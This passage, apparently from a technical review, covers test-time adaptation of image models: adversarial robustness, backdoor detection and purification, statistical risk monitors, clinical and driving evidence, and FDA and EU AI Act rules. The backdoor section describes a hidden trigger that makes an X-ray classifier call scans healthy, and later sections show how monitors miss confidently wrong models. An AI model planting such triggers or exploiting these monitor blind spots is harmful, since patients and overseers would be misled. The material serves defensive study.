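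ReACT-CLIP's average accuracy over 12 datasets stayed at about 60% as the permitted change to each pixel rose from 1/255 to 16/255, while earlier defences got much worse. Its noise formula was fitted to labelled adversarial images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets.

These attacks are designed against CLIP without the added defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) notes that R-TPT and two other CLIP defences were tested the same way, and argues that this is realistic because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know what the operator has added. That may be true of a casual attacker, but the CLIP results provide little evidence about a determined one, because the defences that Croce's group re-evaluated also looked strong until someone designed attacks for them.

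Results for the same defence also vary widely between papers. R-TPT's accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-100 images was 18.5% in Su and Balogh's tests but 58.3% in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026). The latter paper's own defence reached 60.7% on ImageNet, compared with 60.0% for R-TPT, but only 28.6% on CIFAR-100.

### Backdoors that arrive with the model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, for example by adding altered images to its training data. The model works normally unless an input contains a specific trigger. Suppose someone has tampered with the vendor's X-ray classifier so that it labels any image with a small mark in one corner as healthy.

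The hospital can't discover the backdoor from a stream in which the mark never appears. Suppose the backdoored model and a clean one give the same output for every image without the mark. Their predictions on this stream then have the same entropy, and no test based on those predictions can tell the models apart. A real backdoored model would differ slightly from a clean one in its weights and outputs, but the hospital has no clean version to compare it with.

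Adaptation does not reliably remove a backdoor either. A loss computed on images without the trigger does not measure how the model responds to the trigger. The updates might weaken the backdoor by accident, but the stream would not show whether they had. Resetting the model would restore the backdoor, because it is part of the source weights.

The trigger may take a long time to appear. If one image in 10,000 contains it, there is a 90% chance that the next 1,000 images contain none. An attacker can also hold the trigger back until it is useful. Test-time defences therefore examine each image as it arrives.

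One approach is to alter the image and check whether the prediction changes in an unusual way. TeCo, introduced in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), applies common corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C. Predictions for clean images tend to be about equally robust to different corruptions. Predictions for images with a trigger may be less consistent, because some corruptions destroy the trigger and others leave it intact. For example, the prediction for a clean X-ray might change at severity 3 or 4 under every corruption, while the prediction for an X-ray with the mark might change at severity 1 under blur but stay the same at severity 5 under changed brightness.

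TeCo needs only the model's final decisions and no clean data, so it would work even with an API that returns just the top class. But testing all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities would take 75 calls per image, which would cost 24 cents at Clarifai's price. TeCo could also raise false alarms on images from a new scanner. If those images are already noisy, a little more noise might change the prediction while a change in brightness does not, even if they contain no trigger.

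Object detectors need a different check because they predict several objects and their positions, not just one label. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduces TRACE, which checks for unusual consistency or inconsistency in an image's detections when the image is transformed. TRACE also needs no training data or access to the model's weights.

Purification aims to remove the trigger and still give a prediction. This resembles the diffusion-based cleaning of natural corruptions, but the software has never seen the trigger, and there may not be one. *Mask and Restore* (2023) uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, to search for regions that could contain a trigger and restore them. Restoring only those regions, instead of regenerating the whole image, is meant to keep predictions on clean images almost unchanged.

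*SemPurify* (October 2026) transforms the image to disrupt the trigger, then restores it with a text-to-image model. The restoration is guided by an embedding and descriptive tags that record what the image shows, because ordinary restoration can change the content along with the trigger. In experiments, the method removed backdoors from classifiers, CLIP-style encoders and generative models while largely preserving the images' meaning.

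These methods need no training data from the vendor, but they need a restoration model that suits the images. *Mask and Restore* warns that a generator trained on different images may change details even when the result looks similar overall. On chest X-rays, a model trained on ordinary photographs could remove a small tumour along with, or instead of, a trigger. A hospital might therefore do better to flag suspicious images for a radiologist instead of restoring them.

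## Monitoring an adapting model with statistical guarantees

An adapting model can fail because of an attack, a collapse or a shift too severe to correct, and its predictions may look as confident as before. Its operator needs an alarm that sounds when the error rises. False alarms should be rare, because each alarm may mean taking the model out of use. Statistical monitors limit the chance of a false alarm, however long they run.

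### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the hospital receives confirmed diagnoses and, after each batch, recomputes a 95% confidence interval for the model's error rate. If it checked only once, after a number of batches fixed in advance, the interval would miss the true rate 5% of the time. But the hospital checks after every batch and acts on the first bad result. Over 20 equal batches, at least one interval misses the true rate about 25% of the time, and with unlimited checks, a miss is eventually certain.

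A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are all correct together with the stated probability. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference in where "for every t" stands:

Confidence interval: for every t, P(θ is in C_t) ≥ 1 − α

Confidence sequence: P(for every t, θ is in C_t) ≥ 1 − α

Here θ is the true value and C_t is the interval after t observations. Under the second condition, the hospital can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

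One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat the data as a betting game. To test whether the error rate is 10%, the hospital starts with one unit of play money and multiplies it by 2.8 after each wrong prediction and by 0.8 after each correct one. If the rate really is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, in a fair game in which the money never goes negative, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1/α is at most α. If the money reaches 20, the hospital can reject a 10% error rate at the 5% level, whenever that happens. If the true error rate is 30%, the money typically reaches 20 after about 20 diagnoses. The hospital can play a similar game for every possible error rate and discard each rate whose game reaches 20. The lowest remaining rate is a lower bound on the true error rate that is valid at all times.

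Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compared a betting bound with an ordinary one on up to 1,000 simulated observations. Each bound was supposed to exceed the true mean at most 10% of the time. When they recomputed the bounds as data arrived, the ordinary bound's error rate soon exceeded this limit, while the betting bound's stayed within it. They also tried dividing the 10% among the checks, which is valid but gave looser bounds because it doesn't account for how much data successive checks share.

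Continuous checking requires a wider interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, report that it need be less than twice the ordinary width. After 1,000 diagnoses, an ordinary 95% interval extends at most about 3.1 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a good confidence sequence would extend at most about 6 points.

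### A monitor with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds to detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. They track the risk, which is the model's expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the risk is the error rate. The running test risk is its average over the stream so far:

R̄_t = (R_1 + … + R_t) / t

The monitor computes an upper bound U on the source risk once, from a calibration set. It updates a lower bound L_t on the running test risk as labels arrive, and raises an alarm when

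L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. If the running risk never exceeds the source risk by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α_source + α_test, the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. This holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, as long as the loss is bounded and the observations are independent.

Suppose the X-ray classifier misclassifies 8% of 1,000 calibration images. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) with α_source = 2.5% adds 4.3 points, so U is 12.3%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when L_t passes 17.3%. The hospital wants to know when the error exceeds 13%, but an error of 15% might never set off the alarm. Bounds that account for how much the losses vary are tighter.

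In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested for a 10-point rise in error. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds a monitor directly from betting and uses it to track outlier detection and how often prediction sets miss the true label.

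A running average can respond slowly after a long good period. If the classifier has an 8% error over 5,000 images and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 1,470 images to pass 13%, about a week at the hospital. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step and respond to the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits only how often false alarms occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in loss.

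### Uncertainty in place of labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) extends the monitor to unlabelled streams for a model that does not change. The method trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, flags inputs whose predicted error exceeds a threshold, and tracks the share flagged. The second model can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to rank most high-error inputs above low-error ones. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that flagged inputs with low true error are no more common in the stream than in the source data.

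Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, adapted this approach to a model that keeps changing. R_k now means the risk of the model p_k in use at step k, so the running risk covers the whole sequence of adapted models. The comparison is still with the original model on source data. Their monitor also needs no second model, because it uses the adapted model's own uncertainty:

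u = 1 − (highest class probability)

The software flags an image if u exceeds a threshold λ. The error rate can then be split up as

error = P(flagged) − P(flagged but right) + P(not flagged but wrong)

Only P(flagged) can be measured without labels. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, averaged over the stream,

P(flagged but right) ≤ P₀(flagged but right) + P(not flagged but wrong)

where P₀ refers to the source model on source data. In other words, needless flags may become more common, but only by as much as the missed errors make up for. Substituting this into the equation gives

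error ≥ P(flagged) − P₀(flagged but right)

The last term comes from the calibration set. The table applies the bound to the X-ray classifier in three situations, with all values given as percentages of images.

| Images | Flagged | Flagged but right | Not flagged but wrong | True error | Lower bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 | – | – |
| New scanner, errors mostly uncertain | 30 | 9 | 7 | 28 | 26 | Holds |
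| New scanner, model needlessly uncertain | 30 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 26 | Fails |
| New scanner, model confidently wrong | 10 | 4 | 34 | 40 | 6 | Holds |

With the alarm level at 17.3%, the monitor would correctly detect the first new-scanner case once the allowance for sampling error fell below 8.7 points. In the needlessly uncertain case, it would raise a false alarm, because the true error is within the tolerance. In the confidently wrong case, it would raise no alarm even though the model misclassifies 40% of patients. The assumption holds in that case, and the bound is correct but far too low to be useful.

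For losses that can take intermediate values, such as the Brier score, which also measures calibration, the method needs a second threshold to define a high loss, and the bound on the risk is looser. Schirmer and colleagues recover some sensitivity by tracking how often the loss is high rather than the average loss.

The threshold λ has to change with the model. Tent lowers uncertainty as it runs, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer images whether or not the predictions improved. After each update, the software runs the adapted model on the calibration set and chooses the λ that best separates right from wrong predictions there. Its criterion is the F1 score:

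F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts wrong predictions that the threshold flags, FP counts correct ones that it flags, and FN counts wrong ones that it misses. On the calibration set in the table, these counts are 60, 40 and 20, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The recalibration takes a lot of compute, because with 1,000 calibration images and test batches of 32, the model processes about 31 calibration images for every new one. Schirmer and colleagues suggest recalibrating less often, and found that using only 100 calibration images delayed detection slightly at most.

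### Tests on adapting models

The main experiments used 1,000 labelled source images, an error-rate tolerance of 0.05, and Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT as adaptation methods. The total false-alarm limit was 20%, which is high for a hospital.

On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every method. With batches of 32, that is under 800 images, or four days of X-rays at the hospital. The alarm did not sound on unshifted ImageNet images, or on satellite photographs from later years than the training data, where the error rose steadily but remained within the tolerance. It correctly detected a harmful rise in error when a model trained on school portraits from 1930 to 1969 was tested on portraits from 1970 to 2013.

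Simpler monitors did worse. One that treated uncertainty as the true loss raised a false alarm for CoTTA on unshifted images and missed the harmful rise for every method on the portraits. The bound by Amoukou and colleagues, designed for fixed models, also raised a false alarm for CoTTA and missed the severe noise in three of five cases.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on a collapsing model by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mild noise. They raised the tolerance to 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The alarm sounded shortly after the collapse, which is encouraging because the monitor relies on the model's uncertainty, and a collapsed model is confident about everything. The calibration labels probably explain the success, because if the collapsed model is also wrong on almost every calibration image, the recalibrated threshold will flag nearly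 everything.

The monitor failed for T3A and STAD, which adapt only the final layer. Both methods rescale the class templates at each step, which at first makes the uncertainty nearly the same for all images, so no threshold separates right from wrong predictions well. The bound became too loose to detect even severe noise. Replacing uncertainty with the distance from an image's features to the nearest class template gave a much tighter bound. The experimenters had labels that revealed the missed alarm, but a hospital without labels would not have known that the monitor had failed.

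### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. How many harmful shifts a monitor catches, and how soon, depends on the data. Amoukou and colleagues tested their monitor on models that predict income from US census records, applying each model to data from other states and later years. About 2% of the alarms were false, but the monitor caught only 48% of the harmful shifts. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's delays may be too long when a late alarm does more harm than a false one.

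Even the limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about errors in the stream, which nobody can check without labels. The lack of labels also makes it impossible to tell from the images alone whether to adapt. In the main experiments, the assumption held at most time steps, with small violations early in some streams. The only lasting violation occurred with the unadapted source model under severe noise, where the threshold stayed fixed.

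The images also have to be independent, and frames from a car's camera are not. The method needs a labelled calibration set, which is missing if the vendor supplied only the model. A hospital that used the classifier for years with its old scanner could use scans with confirmed diagnoses from that period. The monitor would then compare current error with the error on the old scanner.

### Betting on entropy

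POEM uses a betting game both to detect a shift and to adapt the model. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, begin by recording the distribution of the source model's prediction entropy on held-out source images, which can be unlabelled. For each new image, the software computes u, the share of source images with lower entropy than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The software bets against this by multiplying its play money by

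1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε is now the size and direction of the bet, between −2 and 2, chosen from earlier images. With ε = 1, an image at the 90th percentile of source entropy multiplies the money by 1.4, and one at the 20th percentile multiplies it by 0.7. By Ville's inequality, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the entropies still follow the source distribution.

The bet also supplies a target for adaptation. POEM replaces u with

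Q(u) = εu²/2 + (1 − ε/2)u

and updates the normalisation weights to bring the image's entropy closer to the source entropy at that percentile. For the image at the 90th percentile, Q is 0.855, so the update lowers its entropy slightly. If the new images have unusually low entropy, ε becomes negative and the target is higher than the current entropy. If nothing has changed, ε stays near zero and so do the updates. Tent, by contrast, lowers entropy even when the model already suits the data.

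On ImageNet-C at severity 5, with one image per batch, POEM raised a ViT's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for EATA. With a group-normalised ResNet-50, it was only 0.3 points ahead of EATA. On unshifted images, all the methods kept about the same accuracy, but POEM changed the weights and calibration much less than the others.

The betting test detects changes in entropy, which need not mean more errors, so as an alarm it serves a different purpose from Schirmer's monitor. If the classifier is less certain about diseased lungs, a rise in disease will raise average entropy even if the scanner is unchanged. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that such label shift could trigger unnecessary adaptation. A confidently wrong model might also produce the same entropies as before. Bar and colleagues suggest using the test to decide when to reset the model, but successful entropy matching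 slows the growth of the play money, so the updates can remove the evidence that the test depends on.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found serious problems with using one signal both to adapt and to monitor forecasting models. It examined models that predict 96 steps ahead and learn from the true values when these arrive. The monitor bets on forecast errors and assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. But consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values, so their errors rise and fall together.

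In a simulation where nothing changed, the standard test had a false-alarm limit of 5%. It gave a false alarm in two or three of 60 runs when every forecast used fresh values, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. On real data without added corruption, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. The standard test also raised alarms on the errors of frozen models, so adaptation was not the only cause. An image classifier does not reuse labels in this way, but several X-rays of one patient could create a similar dependence.

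Adaptation also hid real changes in the data. After Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, a detector monitoring the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one monitoring the adapted model's errors did so in none. The missing alarms are appropriate if the adapted model has really recovered. But the frozen model's errors show more clearly whether the data have changed, so it is worth keeping a copy of that model running.

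### Adding a few labels

A small number of current labels removes the need for the assumption about uncertainty. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error ≈ A + (B − C)

where A is the deployed model's apparent error on unlabelled images, judged by the other model's labels. B is its true error on the labelled images, and C is its apparent error on those same images.

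Suppose a radiologist labels 20 of the day's 200 X-rays, chosen at random, and a second classifier labels all 200. The deployed classifier disagrees with the second one on 12% of the 180 images the radiologist didn't label and on two of the 20 she did. It is wrong on three of those 20. Its estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. This estimate is correct on average even if the second classifier is poor, because the radiologist's labels correct for its mistakes. A good second classifier makes the estimate less noisy, so an alarm can sound sooner. The hospital cannot use the deployed classifier as the second one, because both disagreement rates would be zero and the estimate would depend only on the 20 labelled images.

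*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses no current labels to estimate a model's present performance and how much performance the operator could recover by fixing each detected problem. The paper warns that these estimates can be inaccurate if several problems occur together and the test represents only one.

### Responding to an alarm

The algorithm by Schirmer and colleagues stops adapting the model after an alarm. The operator can then restore the source model or take the system offline for retraining, but a hospital without the training data cannot retrain the model itself.

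Restoring the source model undoes harmful updates, including any that caused a collapse, but it doesn't address the shift itself or a backdoor in the original weights. Monitoring a frozen copy of the source model alongside the adapted one can help decide whether to restore it. Restoring is reasonable if the alarm sounds only for the adapted model, but if it sounds for both, the source model is probably unsafe too. This comparison is less reliable without labels, because the assumption behind Schirmer's monitor failed for the unadapted model under severe noise.

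The way a system resets also needs testing. Han and colleagues' monitor responded to alarms partly by resetting the adapter's record of its own uncertainty, without restoring the adapter's original settings. When true values arrived immediately, forecasts became wildly wrong in 60 of 450 runs with this reset and in one without it. When the values arrived with a realistic delay, this happened in two runs with the reset and three without it. Restarting a monitor also creates a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is limited to 5% per monitoring period, the chance of at least one false alarm over five periods could be as high as 25%.

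A model that abstains withholds its predictions on uncertain images and passes those images to staff. In the first new-scanner case in the table, it would abstain on 30% of images, or 60 X-rays a day. The error rate would be 10% on the remaining images, compared with 28% on all images. In the confidently wrong case, abstaining would reduce the error rate only from 40% to 38%. Abstaining therefore protects against low-confidence errors, but hardly at all against confident ones.

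A radiologist who reads every image independently can also catch confident errors, but the model then saves little work. Reading a random sample takes less time and provides labels for a more reliable monitor, which could show whether the alarm was false. But patients outside the sample would still depend on the model's predictions, so it is safer to have a radiologist read every image until the hospital knows the cause of the alarm.

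## Use in medicine, driving and robotics

Nearly all the evidence on adaptation in these fields comes from recorded data. Researchers run a model on images that a hospital or a car collected earlier and compare its predictions with existing labels. Some studies simulate part of the shift, and robotics has a few physical demonstrations. None of the studies below compared an adapting model with a frozen one in live use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large pretrained models, found that direct evidence on continual adaptation came mostly from sequences of benchmark tasks rather than from clinics followed over time.

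### Medical images from other hospitals

Tent can collapse under naturally occurring shifts as well as artificial corruptions. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) used 455,954 small images of breast tissue from five hospitals with different scanners and staining procedures. They trained models on one hospital's images to tell tumour from normal tissue, adapted them to another hospital, and tested them on images not used for adaptation.

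A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all pairs of hospitals, was 87.4% without adaptation and 87.9% with Tent. But on a substantial fraction of the pairs, Tent reduced accuracy to about 50%, chance level. Before adaptation, a model trained at hospital 2 classified 85% of hospital 5's images as normal, although only half of them were. After Tent, it classified all of them as normal. On hospital 4's images, Tent reduced the share that the same model classified as normal from 63% to 52%, close to the true share. Nielen and colleagues conclude that a severe shift moves many images of one class across the decision boundary, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the mistake.

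Their remedy, DSBR, multiplies the entropy of each image by

1 / (K · P)

where K is the number of classes and P is the share of recent images that the model assigned to the same class. If 85% of predictions are "normal", each of those images gets a weight of 0.59 and each predicted tumour a weight of 3.33, so both classes contribute equally to the update. DSBR reached 96.5% without collapsing on any pair, and it needs only the model and the test stream. However, the tissue images were half tumour. At a hospital where 10% of patients are ill, a model with the right class frequencies would give each predicted case of disease nine times the weight of a healthy prediction, which could push it towards false alarms. DSBR also helped less elsewhere. On mammograms, it raised balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) from 59.4% to 62.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

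Many medical models outline an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease. The usual score for this task, called segmentation, is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted area + true area)

The overlap score for segmentation ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect outline. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied segmentation models to ten new datasets covering the prostate, eye, heart, abdomen and brain. It compared fixed methods with a new system in which a language model proposes adaptations and a separate check decides whether to replace the original model.

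| Method | Labelled images from new site | Average Dice | Datasets made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 0.483 | – |
| Re-estimated statistics | 0 | 0.439 | 6 of 10 |
| Tent | 0 | 0.457 | 6 of 10 |
| SAR | 0 | 0.278 | 7 of 10 |
| EATA | 0 | 0.277 | 7 of 10 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 0 | 0.502 | 0 of 10 |
| Fine-tuning part of the network | 20 | 0.697 | 1 of 10 |
| MedAdaptAgent | 20 | 0.774 | 0 of 10 |

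In the worst cases, SAR and EATA reduced the score on one set of eye photographs from 0.744 to zero. Tent lowered the score on abdominal scans from 0.723 to 0.324 but raised it on another set of eye photographs from 0.383 to 0.707. Without labels, MedAdaptAgent avoided harm mainly by keeping the original model on eight of the ten datasets. It accepted a change only when a score based on the predictions agreed with GPT-5.2's visual comparison of the outlines. Choosing the model with the lowest entropy would have replaced the original on nine of the ten datasets and worsened results on five.

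Twenty labels helped far more than any method without labels, partly because three of the original models had scores below 0.1 and needed retraining more than a small correction. The results come from single runs, and images of the same patient could appear in both the adaptation and test sets, so the gains may be smaller for new patients. Adapting with labels can also make a model worse, as 9 of MedAdaptAgent's 52 decisions did in a separate classification test that usually used 12 labels.

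The benefit also depends on the type of image. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 methods on seven types of medical image in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*. All 20 improved the average Dice score for livers in CT scans from 20 patients, but only six did so for tissue slides. For a model trained on chest X-rays from Shenzhen and tested on 138 from Montgomery County in the United States, Tent raised the Dice score for lung outlines from 0.909 to 0.933. This is encouraging for a hospital with a new scanner, although finding the lungs is much easier than finding disease in them.

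Part of a result can also get worse even when the average improves. On brain scans from 60 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, Tent raised the score for outlining the tumour core from 0.51 to 0.60 but lowered the score for the whole tumour, including the surrounding swelling, from 0.75 to 0.73. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the swelling's blurred edges, which confidence-based methods tend to cut off. On the liver scans, Tent improved the overlap, but a measure of the largest gaps between the predicted and true edges rose from 13.9 to 23.1, so a surgeon planning where to cut might prefer the unadapted model.

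The best choice can also depend on the scanner. Huang (2026), in *When Online Adaptation Hurts*, trained a heart-segmentation model on images from Siemens scanners and tested it on images from Philips, GE and Canon scanners. The frozen model beat all five adapting methods on Philips and GE images. On Canon images, Tent raised the score from 0.727 to 0.761, while CoTTA reduced it to 0.640. Averaging the frozen model's predictions over 28 resized and flipped copies of each image improved the result on all three scanners by about one point. The paper is labelled a research draft and gives no uncertainty intervals, so small differences may be due to chance.

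These comparisons are mainly between hospitals, organs and scanners, so they provide little evidence about whether adaptation works equally well for different groups of patients. The closest evidence comes from training with labels. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, added three kinds of trained classifier to a frozen chest X-ray model. Better average performance did not consistently narrow the performance gaps between patients of different race or sex. Entropy minimisation has no term that would narrow these gaps, so a hospital would need labels to measure performance separately for each group.

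### Driving in changing weather

The tests on driving also use recorded images. In the experiments described earlier, re-estimating batch statistics failed on rainy footage shown in its original order, while CoTTA kept its accuracy through repeated fog, night, rain and snow. The rain in the footage was simulated. CoTTA's ten rounds repeated the same images, so they test forgetting more than the ability to cope with new roads. Both experiments scored the labels given to objects or pixels, not whether a car would brake or steer better.

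In driving, making the images in a batch less correlated means taking longer to collect them. A camera that records 30 frames a second fills a batch of 64 in 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 59 metres, so the batch shows little more than one stretch of road. Taking one frame per second would give more varied images, but filling the batch would take over a minute.

The software can classify each frame immediately with its current weights and update them in the background, rather than wait for a full batch. However, the first frames after a sudden change, such as driving out of a tunnel into snow, are still classified by a model adapted to the old conditions. ETA's computation also added 58 ms per batch in the Tempora tests, during which a car at the same speed would travel 1.6 metres. Those tests used a desktop graphics card, whereas a car's computer also has to run other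 software. Per-frame methods avoid mixing one scene with the next, but they may be too slow if they need dozens of altered copies of each frame.

### A robot planner that checks its feedback

Robots can obtain more informative feedback than a stream of images, because software or people can examine a plan before the robot carries it out. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, use such feedback to adapt a planner for tabletop tasks. The system keeps a library of written safety rules, such as moving sharp objects away before reaching past them. It works as follows:

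1. A small model selects the rules that apply to the task and the scene.
2. GPT-5.5 writes a plan using those rules.
3. A second vision-language model, the inspector, passes the plan or rejects it. If it rejects the plan, it supplies a corrected set of rules and a corrected plan.
4. The planner tries again with the corrected rules. After three rejections, the robot asks a person for help.
5. A reviewer, also GPT-5.5, checks the inspector's corrections. Only approved corrections update the rule selector, the inspector and the library.

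The last step is a safeguard that Tent lacks, since Tent learns from every prediction. But the reviewer is another AI model, so it can approve a mistake. The feedback is much closer to labelled data than to an unlabelled stream, because each correction includes the rules that should have applied. A hospital would get comparable feedback only if another system or a radiologist reviewed its X-rays.

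Wu and colleagues ran their system on 50 recorded scenes in five groups of ten, testing it on each group before it learned from that group. People then judged whether the final plans were safe and complete.

| Scenes already used for adaptation | Applicable rules found | Plans that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 21% | 40% |
| 20 | 46% | 20% |
| 30 | 44% | 20% |
| 40 | 23% | 50% |

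The rise from 30% to 50% is weak evidence of improvement, because it is a change from three approved plans out of ten to five. Over all four groups tested after adaptation began, people approved 13 of 40 plans, or 32.5%. The groups also differed in difficulty, and the experiment did not include an unadapted system tested on the same scenes.

The team also ran the planner on a physical robot and illustrated it with two tasks. In one, the robot moved a bottle out of the way before picking up a ball. In the other, it put away a pair of scissors before moving a roll of tape. These demonstrations show that a robot can carry out the plans, but they do not measure how often adaptation prevents accidents. Wu and colleagues note that their system does not replace collision avoidance and that they have not tested its stability over longer periods.

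### When the tested version is no longer running

A validation study measures one particular set of weights. If a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day then switches on Tent and updates the classifier after every 64 images, it will produce about 1,140 versions in a year, none of which the study tested. The same X-ray could also receive different diagnoses in March and in June, depending on the patients who came in between.

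*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the traditional alternative, a "locked" model, which always gives the same result for the same input. Locking prevents model changes from introducing behaviour that nobody has evaluated. It also makes errors easier to trace, because investigators can rerun the original image through the original model. With an adapting model, they would need the weights in use when the error occurred. Tent changes less than 1% of the weights, so saving the changed ones takes little storage, but each saved version would still be untested.

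Privacy is another reason for caution. Maharana and colleagues warn that gradient updates can leave information about individual test images in the weights, even after the hospital deletes the images. This matters if the hospital later shares the adapted model with the vendor.

The case for adapting is that a locked model's performance can decay as clinical conditions change, which Burgon and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme example from ordinary photographs, *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* reports that a frozen ResNet-50 fell from 76% accuracy on clean images to 1.3% under the hardest corruptions. A validation study on an old scanner would not have covered a new one, whether or not the model adapts.

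Freezing is still the better default for a diagnostic model. If the hospital tests a frozen model on labelled images from its new scanner, the result stays relevant until conditions change again. With continuous updates, the model can deteriorate the next day even if nothing else changes. When the frozen model does badly in that test, adaptation becomes worth trying, but the hospital can adapt a copy, freeze it, test it and only then put it into use. Burgon and colleagues call models updated in such separate steps "adaptive", as opposed to continuously learning, and propose three measures for each step:

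learning = new model on new data − old model on new data

potential = old model on old data − old model on new data

retention = new model's weighted average score on earlier datasets

Suppose the vendor's classifier scores 0.90 on images from the old scanner and 0.80 on images from the new one. After adaptation, it scores 0.82 on the old images and 0.88 on the new. The potential is 0.10, the learning is 0.08 and the retention is 0.82. The update recovers most of the loss on the new scanner, but a hospital that still uses the old one would do better to keep the original model for it. All three measures require labels. Burgon and colleagues tested them on chest X-rays with simulated changes in the patient population. The updates in those experiments also used labels, so the results do not show that unlabelled updates are safe.

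Some test-time methods fit the definition of a locked system. If a method adapts to one image at a time, resets completely afterward and makes no new random choices, it always gives the same answer for the same image, so the hospital can validate the model and the adaptation procedure together. The same applies to Huang's fixed average over 28 copies.

### What the FDA and the EU AI Act require

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. It is a set of recommendations and not a binding rule. It asks for three things:

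- a description of the planned changes, including whether software makes them automatically and whether they differ between sites;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against set criteria and releasing updates;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each, so automatic adaptation at individual hospitals is possible in principle. A plan for Tent can specify the learning rate and the weights that may change, but it also needs evidence that an updated model still performs well enough, and entropy does not provide that. A plan for periodic updates, each tested on recent labelled images, would be much easier to justify.

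The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment, as diagnostic software usually does. Three of its provisions matter most here:

- Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels seems to raise exactly this concern.
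- Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change, but exempts changes to a learning system that the provider specified and documented in advance.
- Under Article 25, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

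These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted set their starting date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU's separate rules on medical devices already apply.

### What a buyer could do under these rules

Under both systems, the company that seeks approval writes the plan for updates. If that plan does not cover Tent, a hospital that adds Tent to an approved classifier in the United States would be using the device outside its authorisation and might itself face a manufacturer's obligations. Under the AI Act, the hospital would have to show that the unplanned updates do not affect compliance, or it would become the provider of the modified system.

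| Task | Can the hospital do it with only the model? |
|---|---|
| Describe the adaptation method and limit its settings | Yes |
| Record each version and restore an earlier one | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Test a version on local patients | Yes, with confirmed diagnoses |
| Document the original training data and methods | No, only the vendor can |
| Show that performance on the original population has not fallen | Only with suitable labelled data |
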